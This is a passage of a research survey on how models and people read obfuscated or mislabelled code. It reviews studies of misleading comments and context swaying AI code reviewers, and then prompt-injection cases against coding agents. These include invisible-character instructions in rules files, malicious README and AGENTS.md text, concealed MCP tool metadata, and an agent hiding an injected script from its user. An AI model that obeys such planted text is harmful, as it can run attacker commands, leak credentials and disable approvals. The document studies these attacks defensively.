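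The similarity may also decrease as models improve. The researchers mention evidence from ordinary language that models become less like human readers beyond a certain size.

### Which reader has the advantage?

Models have the clearest advantage over people with long files in which a tool has scrambled the names and strings. A model can read such a file in seconds and suggest a new name for everything in it, whereas Ceccato's students needed far longer just to find the right lines. Models probably do better with obscure language rules too, such as the leading-zero rule, because their training data describes those rules many times. But without error rates for models on Gopstein's examples, this is only a reasonable guess.

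When control flow is tangled, being able to run the program may matter more than whether the reader is a person or a model. Most of Regano's students could repair a flattened program when they had a debugger, while Nguyen's students, working on paper, usually failed with much shorter functions. The tasks were too different for an exact comparison. Models also benefit from tools, as they did in Graves's tests with hidden messages.

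People may still be better than models at noticing when obfuscated code is out of place. A reviewer knows that a colleague's small bug fix shouldn't contain a flattened function, and can ask why it does. A model asked only to explain the function may do so without questioning why it is there.

Models seem to be gaining an advantage over people in reading obfuscated code. In 2023, *Large Language Models for Code Analysis* asked in its subtitle whether models really did their job. Two years later, models in *JsDeObsBench* produced simpler code than the tools they were compared with. Two of these studies used Qwen2.5-Coder, which dates from 2024, and current models can complete much longer programming tasks. The published scores therefore probably understate how well the best models now handle obfuscated code, and there is no reason to think that people have become much better at reading it.

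### How can a person check the model's explanation?

Suppose a model reports that an obfuscated file only converts dates between formats. A reviewer who can't follow the file needs a way to check that claim without relying on the model.

One way to check a model's reading of obfuscated code is to have the model write a readable version and run both versions on the same inputs, in an isolated environment in case the file is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues used this kind of test to check that obfuscation hadn't changed what their functions did. If the outputs differ, the readable version is wrong, but it can also be wrong when they match, because the file may misbehave only in rare conditions, as the altered Linux code did. No automatic method can decide for every pair of programs whether they always behave the same.

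Renaming is much easier to check than restructuring, because in most languages a simple tool can confirm that two versions are identical apart from their names. So it helps to have the model rename everything first and restructure the code in a separate step. But the tool can't check whether the new names are accurate. If the model calls a function `convert_date` and the function also sends the date to a stranger, the reviewer gets a readable program with a misleading name.

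A reviewer can also ask the model for specific claims that are easy to test. If one claim is that a branch never runs, the reviewer can use a debugger to see whether the program enters it during a test. If another is that an encoded string contains a web address, the reviewer can run the decoding step alone and look at the result. Ceccato's students, who had no model, agreed that running the program was useful for understanding obfuscated code.

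All of this takes time, and a large file may contain hundreds of such claims. When the code arrives in a pull request, asking the contributor for the readable source is usually quicker.

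## How much do comments, names and descriptions sway a model's reading of code?

Obfuscation makes code harder to understand by removing meaningful names. A wrong name or comment can do more damage, because it suggests what the code does before the reader has worked through it. A compiler ignores comments and the meaning of names, but a language model processes both along with the code, and a model that reviews pull requests often gets a description of the change as well.

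### Why models use text that the compiler ignores

Programmers mostly write comments and names to help each other, so most are roughly true and it makes sense to rely on them. Some of the information isn't available anywhere else:

```
fee = price * 0.2  # members pay 10%
```

The calculation is valid Python, and nothing in it looks wrong. Only the comment shows there is a mistake, either in the number or in the comment.

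Names can also show what a program is for. In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a program that plays Minesweeper. The model recognised the game when the code had its original names, but with meaningless names it described the changes to a grid line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper. On a larger set of similar programs, removing the meaningful names lowered four models' scores for summarising code by 11 to 29 points. Scores changed much less for solutions to programming puzzles, because these already use names like `a` and `n`.

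When code calls a function defined in another file, the reader may have only the function's name to indicate what it does. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* that such a name is evidence of what the function does, but not proof.

### False comments about security

A developer could try to get a vulnerability (a flaw an attacker can exploit) past an AI reviewer by adding a comment claiming that the security team has already approved the code. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, tested this tactic on 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known vulnerability.

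Thornton prepared up to eight versions of each program, which differed only in their comments. One had no comments, one had accurate comments that pointed out the flaw, and one had neutral comments. In a fourth, the comments subtly misdescribed the code, for example by calling an unsafe database query safe. A fifth combined several kinds of false reassurance, such as invented approvals and claims that protections existed elsewhere. For 30 of the programs, Thornton wrote three more elaborate versions: one with detailed fake review records, one with long comments that drew attention to harmless code, and one with false arguments that cited real security standards.

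The table compares the version without comments to the fifth version. The last two columns count the vulnerabilities for which the result differed when the comments were present.

| Model | Found without comments | Found with false reassurance | Missed only with comments | Found only with comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.0% | 94.0% | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.0% | 91.9% | 3 | 2 |
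| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.9% | 91.9% | 4 | 4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 89.0% | 93.0% | 1 | 5 |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 96.1% | 92.0% | 5 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.0% | 71.0% | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.0% | 72.0% | 10 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53.0% | 58.0% | 12 | 17 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The comments coincided with 48 new misses and 53 new finds, about what we would expect if they had no effect and the models' answers varied a little. Elaborate comments worked no better than simpler ones.

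Thornton also counted 28 cases, across three versions of the reviewing instructions, in which a commercial model missed a flaw only when the false comments were present. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) cites these as a caveat to the overall result. But each model reviewed each version only once, so chance could explain many of them. In the most convincing case, three models missed a flaw in a Java program's permission checks when the program had the same false comment. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* also reports that the checking tool RepoAudit dropped a real finding because of a false safety comment, but in only one of three runs.

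The programs in Thornton's experiment were mostly 15 to 60 lines long, and all of them had vulnerabilities, so a model that reported every possible flaw would have done very well. The comments were also fixed in advance, and people who adapt their text to a particular automated reviewer have had much more success swaying it. *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes scripts that Cloudflare's threat researchers found on the company's platform in March 2026, which contained text meant to influence the AI models checking them.

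### Four defences against false comments

Thornton then tried four defences with four of the commercial models, which had found 92.5% of the vulnerabilities despite the false comments.

| Defence | Vulnerabilities found |
|---|---|
| Remove all comments before the review | 93.2% |
| Warn the model about suspicious comments | 95.1% |
| Review the code with and without comments, and combine the findings | 96.1% |
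| Give the model the findings of an ordinary security scanner to check | 96.9% |

The scanner did best, but the test favoured it. Thornton had already confirmed that ordinary scanners could detect every vulnerability, and the test included no clean programs, so a scanner's false alarms couldn't mislead the model. The defence tests also seem to have included extra versions of the 30 programs with elaborate comments, which most of the models did better on, so small gains are weak evidence that a defence works.

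Thornton advises against removing comments because DeepSeek Chat's score fell from 93% to 89% without them. This is weak evidence, because the comments were false, 89% was the model's score on code that never had comments, and Claude and GPT-5.2 scored higher after the comments were removed. A better reason to keep comments is that true ones can expose mistakes, as in the fee example.

A simpler measure was to tell the models not to trust comments. With that instruction, the commercial models missed four vulnerabilities they had found in uncommented code, compared with 14 under the standard instructions.

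### The same code with a different introduction

Context outside the file had a much larger effect in *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026), by Shahriar, Cai and colleagues. They gave eight models 435 vulnerable pieces of C and C++ code and the 435 corrected versions, as well as 2,212 vulnerable pieces of Python and Java. The models had to label each one safe or vulnerable. The code stayed the same while the researchers changed the request in one of three ways:

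- **The author.** The request attributed the code to a principal security engineer who had worked at Google's Project Zero, a well-known security team, or to a newly hired junior developer.
- **The task.** It mentioned the benefits of correctly recognising safe code, or the damage that a missed vulnerability could cause.
- **An earlier verdict.** It stated that an automated analysis had marked the code as safe, or as vulnerable.

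Each kind of context also had a second wording. For example, one pair described a long-time contributor known for making code faster and a newcomer whose earlier contribution had been rejected as inefficient.

The table shows the share of vulnerable C and C++ code that each model flagged with the alarming version minus the share it flagged with the reassuring one, in percentage points.

| Model | Author | Task | Earlier verdict |
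|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | +12.6 | +36.3 | +9.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | +17.6 | +35.0 | +40.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +16.9 | +19.8 | +25.4 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | +21.6 | +25.5 | +27.7 |
| Mistral Small 3 | +23.5 | +29.7 | −9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −4.4 | +21.5 | −9.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.7 | +13.6 | +28.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.8 | +19.9 | +4.3 |

Averaged over all models, languages and wordings, the gap was 33.2% for the task, 23.5% for the earlier verdict and 18.4% for the author. These figures are relative to each model's normal detection rate, so for a model that normally flags 60% of vulnerable code, a gap of 33% is about 20 percentage points.

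The task wording affected every model in the expected direction. Most of the change came from the reassuring wording, which lowered detection by about 25 points on average compared with a neutral request. The warning about missed vulnerabilities made almost no difference, perhaps because a request to find vulnerabilities already implies that missing one is serious.

The stated author made little difference to how many vulnerabilities Claude caught, because changes in both directions nearly cancelled out. Claude caught 12 vulnerabilities only when the code was attributed to the junior developer, and 15 others only when it was attributed to the security engineer. GPT-5.2 was more likely to flag code attributed to the engineer.

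### More alarms, but not better judgement

Shahriar and colleagues also tested the models on the corrected code, and found that false alarms rose and fell almost exactly as correct detections did. The alarming context made most models more likely to answer "vulnerable" but no better at telling vulnerable code from corrected code. With one wording, GPT-5.2 flagged nine vulnerable pieces of code that it had otherwise called safe, but it clearly identified the real flaw in only two and gave a plainly wrong reason in five.

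Some of this is rational. An earlier scan that flagged a piece of code is some evidence of a problem. And if missing a vulnerability would do great harm, it makes sense to flag code on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms. Shahriar and colleagues agree that context can be useful, but argue that a closer look at harmless code should not lead a model to invent flaws in it. They also note that a reassuring introduction made models miss vulnerabilities they could otherwise detect.

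Their second argument is stronger for code review. A respected author can still make a mistake, and a team that wants to avoid delays usually wants to avoid break-ins too. The model's verdict shouldn't depend on which of these facts the request includes.

### Why did only one study find a large effect?

Thornton found that false reassurance had almost no effect, while Shahriar and colleagues found large effects. Both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the choice of models can't explain the difference. False comments lowered GPT-5.2's detection rate by about one point, while changing the task wording shifted it by more than 21 points.

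One likely reason is where the text appeared. Thornton's false claims were in the code under review, which a security reviewer has reason to distrust. The other study put its context in the request, which normally comes from the person the model is working for. Shahriar and colleagues also see no contradiction, and write that the best models have become resistant to deceptive comments inside code.

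The code in the second study was also harder. Half of the C and C++ samples were vulnerable, and only about half of the models' alarms were correct, so the models were doing little better than guessing. Even a weak hint can sway a model that can't tell from the code whether it is vulnerable. In support of this explanation, the author's identity changed detection by 17 points for flaws that require following the program's logic, but by less than nine for flaws with a recognisable pattern. Difficulty can't fully explain the results, though, because Thornton's weakest model found only about half the flaws and wasn't fooled by the comments either.

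Another difference is that Thornton compared false comments with no comments, while the other study compared reassuring wording with alarming wording, which makes the gap larger. The other study also limited models to a one-word verdict and at most ten words of explanation, so they had little room to work through the code in their answers. Neither study tested the same false claim both in a comment and in the request, which would be the most direct way to measure how much its position matters.

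### Comments and names that describe a different program

False comments do more damage when a model has to predict a program's exact output. In *CodeCrash*, Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) added comments that contradicted the code and asked 17 models to predict the result. Accuracy fell by an average of 13.5 percentage points. Putting similar messages in print statements had nearly the same effect, so removing the comments would not have been enough.

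The models in this test had to answer immediately. Step-by-step reasoning made them more reliable but didn't solve the problem. The final version of *CodeCrash* reports that misleading text and changes to the code's structure reduced accuracy by an average of 23.2% relative to normal, and by 13.8% with step-by-step reasoning. The contrast with Thornton's results makes sense, because a model can recognise many common vulnerabilities from a few lines, whereas predicting an output may take dozens of steps, which the model can skip by relying on a comment that seems to give the answer. All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

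Misleading names can have a similar effect. Shen and colleagues put the names from one program into another, then asked models to choose between descriptions of the two programs.

| Model | Original names | Meaningless names | Names from the other program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.8% | 81.4% | 52.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6% | 98.6% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0% | 98.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.0% | 99.0% | 76.1% |

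Three of the four models did almost as well with meaningless names as with the originals, so they could work out the program's purpose from the code alone. But they chose the wrong description far more often when the names supported it, which means they gave the names too much weight.

The effect nearly disappeared on an easier question. The researchers asked three models what type of data each of 317 variables held, such as a number or a list. The nearby code made the answer clear, and replacing a variable's name with a meaningless or misleading one changed accuracy by no more than about three points.

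Stronger models were also less affected when they had to predict a program's output. In *When Names Disappear*, names that implied the wrong behaviour, such as `compute_max` for a function that adds numbers up, lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick by between 0.3 and 8.9 points. Names made of similar-looking characters often lowered accuracy more, by 24 points for Llama 4 Maverick on the puzzle solutions. This is surprising because a model receives such characters as different tokens, but long strings of them may be hard to keep apart.

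Familiar names can mislead a model even when they are accurate. In the same study, the researchers changed the inputs to published puzzles and checked whether models still gave the old answers. GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names but twice with misleading ones. The original names apparently prompted it to recall answers from its training data instead of working out new ones.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept plausible but wrong names when it reconstructed obfuscated programs. A person who reads the reconstructed version then sees the same wrong names in code that looks much more trustworthy.

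### Are people any harder to mislead?

Programmers look for familiar names and patterns that suggest what code does. Older research cited by Shen and colleagues found that misleading names and patterns can give programmers a false first impression. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) make the best direct comparison with models in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*. They gave seven small models the same short functions that 50 students had worked through in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. The table shows how often the students and the two best models predicted the right output.

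| Reader | Original names | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students with little experience | 34% | 27% | 26% |
| Students with some experience | 45% | 43% | 38% |
| Most experienced students | 40% | 44% | 56% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% |

Misleading names lowered the accuracy of both models by 11 or 12 points and of the less experienced students by about eight. The most experienced students did better with misleading names than with the original ones. The researchers think these students relied more on the code's structure, but the result probably comes from only a few dozen answers, so it could be chance. Both models were tiny by current standards, yet the better one still outscored all but the most experienced students on code with misleading names.

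Earlier information also influences people's judgements. In a classic experiment that Shahriar and colleagues describe, people saw a random number and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. Those who saw 65 guessed 45% on average, and those who saw 10 guessed 25%.

In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020) asked 85 developers to review code and showed some of them an existing comment about a bug. These comments helped reviewers find bugs of a kind they would otherwise have overlooked, and didn't make them less likely to find other kinds. Two-thirds of the participants were professionals, according to *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024).

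This looks better than the models' response to an earlier verdict of "vulnerable", which led them to raise false alarms as well as correct ones. But a comment about a particular bug gives the reviewer something specific to look for, whereas the models got only a verdict. The developers also saw comments that pointed to problems, not false assurances that the code was safe, so we can't tell from the experiment how they would have responded to Thornton's comments.

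False assurances may well work on people too, since even the organiser of the underhanded JavaScript contest found well-commented code easier to skip. In *Towards debiasing code review support*, Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues (2024) designed review tools to counteract confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence of what one already believes. They tested whether developers liked the tools, but not whether the tools helped developers catch more bugs.

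The evidence therefore doesn't show that models are generally more easily misled by text than people are. But their mistakes may be more uniform, because a project that uses one model for every review applies the same tendency to every change, while two colleagues may disagree about whether to trust a senior engineer's code.

### Reviewing without the description

Misleading context is easier to remove from a model's review than from a person's. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) studied AI review tools that had accepted vulnerable changes because of misleading text in the pull request. The tools detected the vulnerability in every affected case when the researchers gave them only the code.

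Withholding the description prevents the model from checking whether the change does what its author says it does. For example, a change described as a spelling correction should not alter how passwords work, but a model that sees only the code can't detect that mismatch.

A project could avoid this by running two separate reviews, one with the description and one without, and having a person look into any disagreement. Thornton's combined review did something similar with comments. Running two reviews costs about twice as much and would probably raise more false alarms, but it makes use of a model's ability to start again without the description, which a person who has read it can't forget.

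## What has happened when coding agents read files that people had approved?

When a model only reviews code, a person may still correct a wrong verdict, but a coding agent can also run commands and change files, so text that influences it may take effect before anyone looks at the result. Since March 2025, security researchers have published several demonstrations in which an agent read an ordinary-looking project file and then did something its user hadn't asked for. In October 2026, a security company reported finding such a file on a customer's computer.

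### How a file reaches the agent

The program around a model, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, opens files for it and assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at one time. The context includes the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any files the program has loaded.

Instruction files go into the context automatically. Codex reads AGENTS.md before doing any work (David, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, 2026). Claude Code has its own format, CLAUDE.md, but since September 2026 it has also read AGENTS.md in folders without a CLAUDE.md (Cornelißen, *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, 2026). Other files enter the context when the agent opens them. To get a program running, an agent will usually look at the README, try a command and read any error message, and all of this text enters the context too.

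A reviewer approves what the screen shows at one moment, but the agent receives the stored characters, perhaps months later. The screen may have omitted some characters, or someone may have changed the text since. The reviewer may also have seen every word and taken it for documentation.

Some agents ask only whether the user trusts a folder. A "yes" then covers every file in it, including files the user has never opened and files added later.

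### A rules file in Cursor and GitHub Copilot

Cursor is a code editor built around language models, and Copilot is GitHub's coding assistant. Teams write rules files to tell these assistants how to format and organise code, and many developers copy such files from public collections.

In March 2025, the security company Pillar Security demonstrated an attack using a rules file that looked like harmless advice on writing web pages but also contained instructions in invisible characters (Karliner, 2025, *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor*). When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, the page included a script from a site under the attacker's control. The agent's reply didn't mention the script, because one of the hidden instructions was not to mention it. A video shows the same thing happening in Copilot.

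The characters were also invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve pull requests, so someone could have added such a file to a public collection even if the maintainers had read every visible word.

Cursor and GitHub both at first placed the responsibility on users. Pillar reported the problem to Cursor on 26 February 2025, and Cursor replied on 6 March that users were responsible for managing the risk. It held the same position two days later, after Pillar had sent a fuller demonstration. GitHub heard about the problem on 12 March and replied the same day that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting Copilot's suggestions. On 1 May, GitHub began to show a warning on its website when a file contains hidden Unicode text. The warning apparently missed some characters, since Makari found in October that GitHub showed no sign of the ones GlassWorm used.

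GitHub's first answer is partly convincing. The harmful script was visible in the finished web page, so a developer who read the page could have found it. But the answer doesn't help the person who approved the rules file, who could see nothing wrong in it. A rules file also affects every later session for everyone on the project, so one approval can lead to many outputs that somebody has to check.

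This was a demonstration, and Karliner reports no victims. The post shows one successful request in each product but gives no success rate, so we can't tell how reliably the hidden text worked. The post also uses the technique in its list of references, where tag characters next to a link about invisible text spell out a request to print 20 evil emoji and add a joke about getting hacked.

### An empty-looking file in Windsurf

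Windsurf is another AI code editor, with an agent called Cascade. In August 2025, Johann Rehberger, who coined the term ASCII smuggling, published a test of Windsurf in Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*. The file looked empty to the developer but contained an instruction written in invisible tag characters. Cascade, running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, followed the instruction and used its web tool.

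The demonstration stopped after that one tool call. Rehberger warns that an agent that uses tools automatically can be made to leak information, and considers this more serious than the text being invisible. Hiding the instruction mainly makes it harder for the user to work out afterwards why the agent acted as it did.

In Rehberger's screenshot, the instruction is invisible in the main window but readable in Windsurf's tiny preview pane, where a very attentive developer could have noticed it.

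As far as Rehberger could tell, Windsurf's own model, SWE-1, could see the characters but couldn't yet interpret them as instructions, which kept it safe from this file. Rehberger expected the risk to grow as models improved. That has been only partly right, since a year later Claude Opus 5 could decode hidden text but declined to follow it.

Two colleagues could therefore approve the same file and get different results. Embrace The Red lists Amp and Amazon Q Developer as agents that deal with these characters before the model receives them, so the file would probably have had no effect in those tools.

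Rehberger told Windsurf about the problem on 30 May 2025. The company confirmed receipt a few days later but then stopped answering, so Rehberger published the finding. Windsurf later got in touch and said it was working on fixes.

### A project with no malicious code in its files

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a demonstration from Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems. Hall and Engelbrecht built a small project with ordinary setup notes and used no invisible characters. Like plenty of legitimate software, the project's program would not start until the user had run a setup command, which the error message named.

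In this scenario, the developer copied a link to the project and asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude Code installed what the project needed, tried the program, read the error message and ran the suggested command. That command started a script that fetched a setting from an internet address record under the attacker's control and ran it as a command. The attacker could then type commands on the developer's computer with all of the developer's permissions, including access to any passwords and keys stored there. The developer saw two lines, a notice that the platform was starting up and a notice that the environment was ready.

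The person and the model saw the same text here. Neither saw the harmful command, because it was never in the project. The attacker could also change the command at any time without touching a file that someone had reviewed.

Hall and Engelbrecht conclude that no scanner would ever catch the attack and no human reviewer would ever see it. This is true of the final command, but it is too strong a claim about the whole project. The setup script contains a visible line that runs whatever the record returns, and a reviewer who understood that line would have good reason to reject it regardless of what the record contained. SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories* repeats that the project contains no malicious code, which depends on whether that line counts as malicious.

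A person who followed the setup notes by hand would have been fooled too. The agent makes the problem worse because it treats the error as a routine obstacle and carries on, so nobody has a chance to question what the script does. It is unclear how often Claude Code would do this, since the post doesn't give the number of attempts. Neither account includes a response from Anthropic.

### Instructions in plain view

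Other demonstrations from 2026 used text that anyone could have read. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, looked at people who use an agent to check someone else's project for security flaws. According to The Hacker News (2026), a short passage in the project's README recommended running a security checker that came with the project. When a user asked for a security test, the agent read the README, treated the checker as part of the job and ran it, which started the attacker's program.

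The agent showed no warning and didn't ask for approval. Claude Code does ask whether the user trusts a folder, and The Hacker News explains that earlier attacks mostly used configuration files that trigger this question. In the previous six months, Anthropic had released three patches against attacks through such files. A README is ordinary text, so those protections didn't apply to it.

This case raises a problem for replacing human review with a model's. The user wanted the agent to judge whether the code was safe, but whoever wrote the code could influence that judgment when the agent read it. False comments hardly affected Thornton's model reviewers, but those reviewers only had to report flaws and couldn't run anything.

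Backslash Security found in July 2026 that Codex, when run in a mode meant for unattended use, followed harmful instructions that were visible in an AGENTS.md file. A patch now stops the text that Backslash used. Backslash argues that the underlying weakness remains, because how strictly Codex checks an action depends on its mode. A team might try an agent interactively, see it ask sensible questions, and then run it unattended with fewer checks.

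In a demonstration by NVIDIA, a project used a malicious library that wrote an AGENTS.md file when it detected Codex. The file contained instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs and to leave this out of summaries and pull request descriptions. Someone who had checked and approved the project's instruction files beforehand wouldn't have seen this one, because it didn't exist yet. The text was in the library's own code, but few people read all the libraries that a project depends on.

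### What an approval dialog may leave out

Agents also receive text from the tools they use. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, such as a calendar or a database. A program called a server sends the agent a name, a description and an explanation of the inputs for each of its tools. The agent's software typically shows some of this text to the user once, in a dialog with a button to allow the server. It then puts the full text into the model's context on every turn.

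The standard doesn't require the text in the dialog to match the text that the model gets. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, July 2026) tested what this allows, using a deliberately malicious server and eight techniques for getting harmful instructions or settings to a model. For each technique, a test program recorded whether the text arrived, whether it passed a simple keyword filter, and whether it was missing from a simulated approval view.

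| Where the harmful text was | Techniques | Passed the filter | Missing from the approval view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Explanation of the inputs | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Tool name | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Error message | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Description changed after approval | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 8 | 4 | 1 |

All eight reached the model's context, but one, which used tag characters, was missing from the approval view. A user would have seen only "Formats code neatly." as the tool's description, while the model also received an instruction to hand over private data.

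Rashidi mainly argues that displaying text and sending it to the model are separate processes that start from the same data, and only the display process skips characters that have no visible shape. The user of an approval dialog therefore approves only the displayed text, which can leave out characters the model receives even if the dialog works as designed.

No humans took part in the test that found only one technique in eight evades human review. A program removed invisible characters from the text and checked whether the instruction was still there. The other seven techniques therefore count as visible, but we don't know whether a person would have read the instruction, understood it or clicked "allow" anyway.

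Some of the seven might never appear in a dialog. Rashidi writes that a typical dialog shows the names of the tools and only sometimes their descriptions, so it might not show instructions in the explanation of an input. An error message arrives while the tool is in use, after the user has approved the tool. In the technique that changed a description, the server first presented a harmless tool for listing files, then later sent a new description under the same name, with an added instruction to read a file of passwords. The standard doesn't require the software to show the user the new version or ask for approval again. More text can probably reach a model unseen than the simulated view suggests.

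Windsurf's preview pane displayed tag characters, so the claim that they have no visible shape in any mainstream program is too broad.

Rashidi repeated the test with three software libraries for building MCP servers, and every result was the same. This supports the argument that the gap comes from the standard and not from one programmer's mistake, but the support is limited because the tests were so similar. All three libraries are for Python, two belong to the same official toolkit, and the filter and the simulated dialog didn't change between runs. The matching results mainly confirm that servers pass on text unchanged, as they are designed to do.

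The study shows that the text can reach a model without appearing on screen. It didn't examine any agent that people use, or test whether a model would obey the instructions. The experiments with hidden text in trivia questions and school assignments suggest that whether a model obeys depends heavily on the model and the request.

### The AGENTS.md file in a Downloads folder

The best evidence of a real attack comes from Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published on 22 October 2026. Forever sells software that monitors AI agents, and on a customer's computer it stopped a coding agent that was about to install `function-color`, an npm package already known to be malicious. The researchers traced the instruction to install it to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

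The file was plain text with no invisible characters. It was about 13 kilobytes long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). It included instructions near the end for Codex to change its settings for the whole computer and install the package. The change would have made Codex load a tool server chosen by the attacker in later sessions, in any folder. Another instruction was to start a second Codex session with the usual approval prompts and isolation switched off.

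The customer hadn't approved this text. Nobody knew the file was there or how it had arrived. But Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and the Downloads folder becomes trusted once the user has worked there. So the earlier approval of the folder also covered a file the user had never seen.

Forever's product blocked the installation before any of the package's code ran. Some reports are unclear about this. For example, the summary of Markovic's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) says the file "tricked OpenAI's Codex into installing malware", but that happened only in the researchers' later tests.

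In those tests, Forever gave Codex the original file on an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the program it was told to run in more than 90% of attempts. Most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once. The damage the package could have done to the customer is uncertain. David notes that the malware campaign behind it targets Windows, yet the file relied on a macOS program.

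The researchers also wrote a similar CLAUDE.md file to test Claude Code. In about half the tests, Claude Code changed its settings to send its traffic to the researchers' server, which exposed the token that keeps the user logged in. An attacker with this token could take over the account. Forever found Claude Code harder to fool than Codex, but the two agents received different files with different aims, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. No one has reported finding the CLAUDE.md version outside the laboratory.

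The weakest part of the account is how the original file got into the folder. Forever showed that a web page can save a file called AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click, and suggests that such attacks will spread this way. David reports that when the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration page, Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but displayed a download notification, while Brave asked first. This shows that the route is possible, but not that anyone used it against the customer. The user must also start an agent in that folder afterwards, which people do to tidy it up or to work with a new download.

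Forever's figures for how many people are exposed are hard to interpret. In its post, Forever states that about half of its customers run a coding agent inside the Downloads folder, but in the summary for managers it states that half of the companies measured had employees who used such agents at all. Both figures are counts of companies, so a single employee could be enough for a company to be included. Cornelißen points out that nobody has independently checked the numbers and that the post is also advertising.

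According to Forever Security, OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. Neither company had publicly responded by 2 November. Forever's conclusion is debatable, because an agent can be designed to follow instruction files without accepting every instruction in them. A file of coding guidelines has no obvious need to change settings for the whole computer or turn off safety checks, and an agent's maker could require the user's explicit consent for either. Codex's trust in a folder is also a design decision, and Downloads is an unusual folder because strangers can add files to it.

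### Was the text hidden, or did nobody read it?

In Pillar's and Rehberger's demonstrations, reading the file carefully in the usual view would not have revealed the instruction, because the display differed from the stored text that influenced the agent. In the cases from AI Now, Backslash and Forever, the screen would have shown everything, but the text had its effect because nobody read it or because it looked like the routine notes that people skim. In 0DIN's project, a visible line fetched a command that nobody could have seen in advance.

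The evidence of harm is stronger for visible text than for invisible text. Forever's file was malicious and on a real computer, and an agent had begun to follow it. Researchers have also shown that visible instructions work on both Codex and Claude Code, and Forever's tests are the only ones among these cases with success rates. For invisible instructions to coding agents, the only public evidence is demonstrations and Rashidi's proof that the characters can be delivered. GlassWorm used invisible characters in real attacks, but to hide a program from people and scanners rather than to instruct a model.

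Google Cloud describes another malicious project file from a real attack, which a human analyst confirmed and Google links to a group it tracks. Opening the project folder in an editor such as VS Code triggers a download of harmful code. The editor, not a language model, acts on the file, so this isn't prompt injection. But it shows that attackers already plant readable files in projects and count on people opening the folder without inspecting it.

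Attackers might prefer visible text for practical reasons. An invisible instruction fails if the agent's software removes the characters or if the model can't decode them, and a simple search can find it. An instruction in ordinary English works with any model and looks like the other sentences in the file. Attackers also gain little by hiding an instruction that nobody was going to read.

None of these accounts describes a real reviewer who read an instruction file, approved it and was harmed as a result. In the demonstrations, the researchers wrote the file and also played the developer, and Forever's customer never looked at the file. The cases are therefore better evidence of what agents do with such text than of what careful reviewers would have caught.

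They also can't show how common the attacks are. Forever noticed its file because the agent tried to install a package already listed as malicious. If the file had named a new package, the installation would have looked routine.

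## Can people catch hidden behaviour in code that an agent wrote?

Coding agents submit much of their work as pull requests, but researchers have rarely tested how well people review an agent's code. They know more about how well people review ordinary code that contains the kind of mistake an honest programmer might make.

### What reviewers find in ordinary code

For an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their higher counts may partly reflect a greater readiness to report code as vulnerable.

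In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues gave 146 people, most of them software developers, about 140 lines of Java code for managing employees' holidays. Of the 146, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. The researchers didn't tell participants at first that the study was about security.

Some participants received code with an SQL injection flaw, which means that the program pastes a user's text straight into a database command, so that a user can change the command by typing the right text. The others received a version in which employees could buy extra days off. Simplified, it did this:

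```
cost = days_to_buy * price_per_day
```

Nothing stopped an employee from entering a negative number. Someone who "bought" minus five days would get money back.

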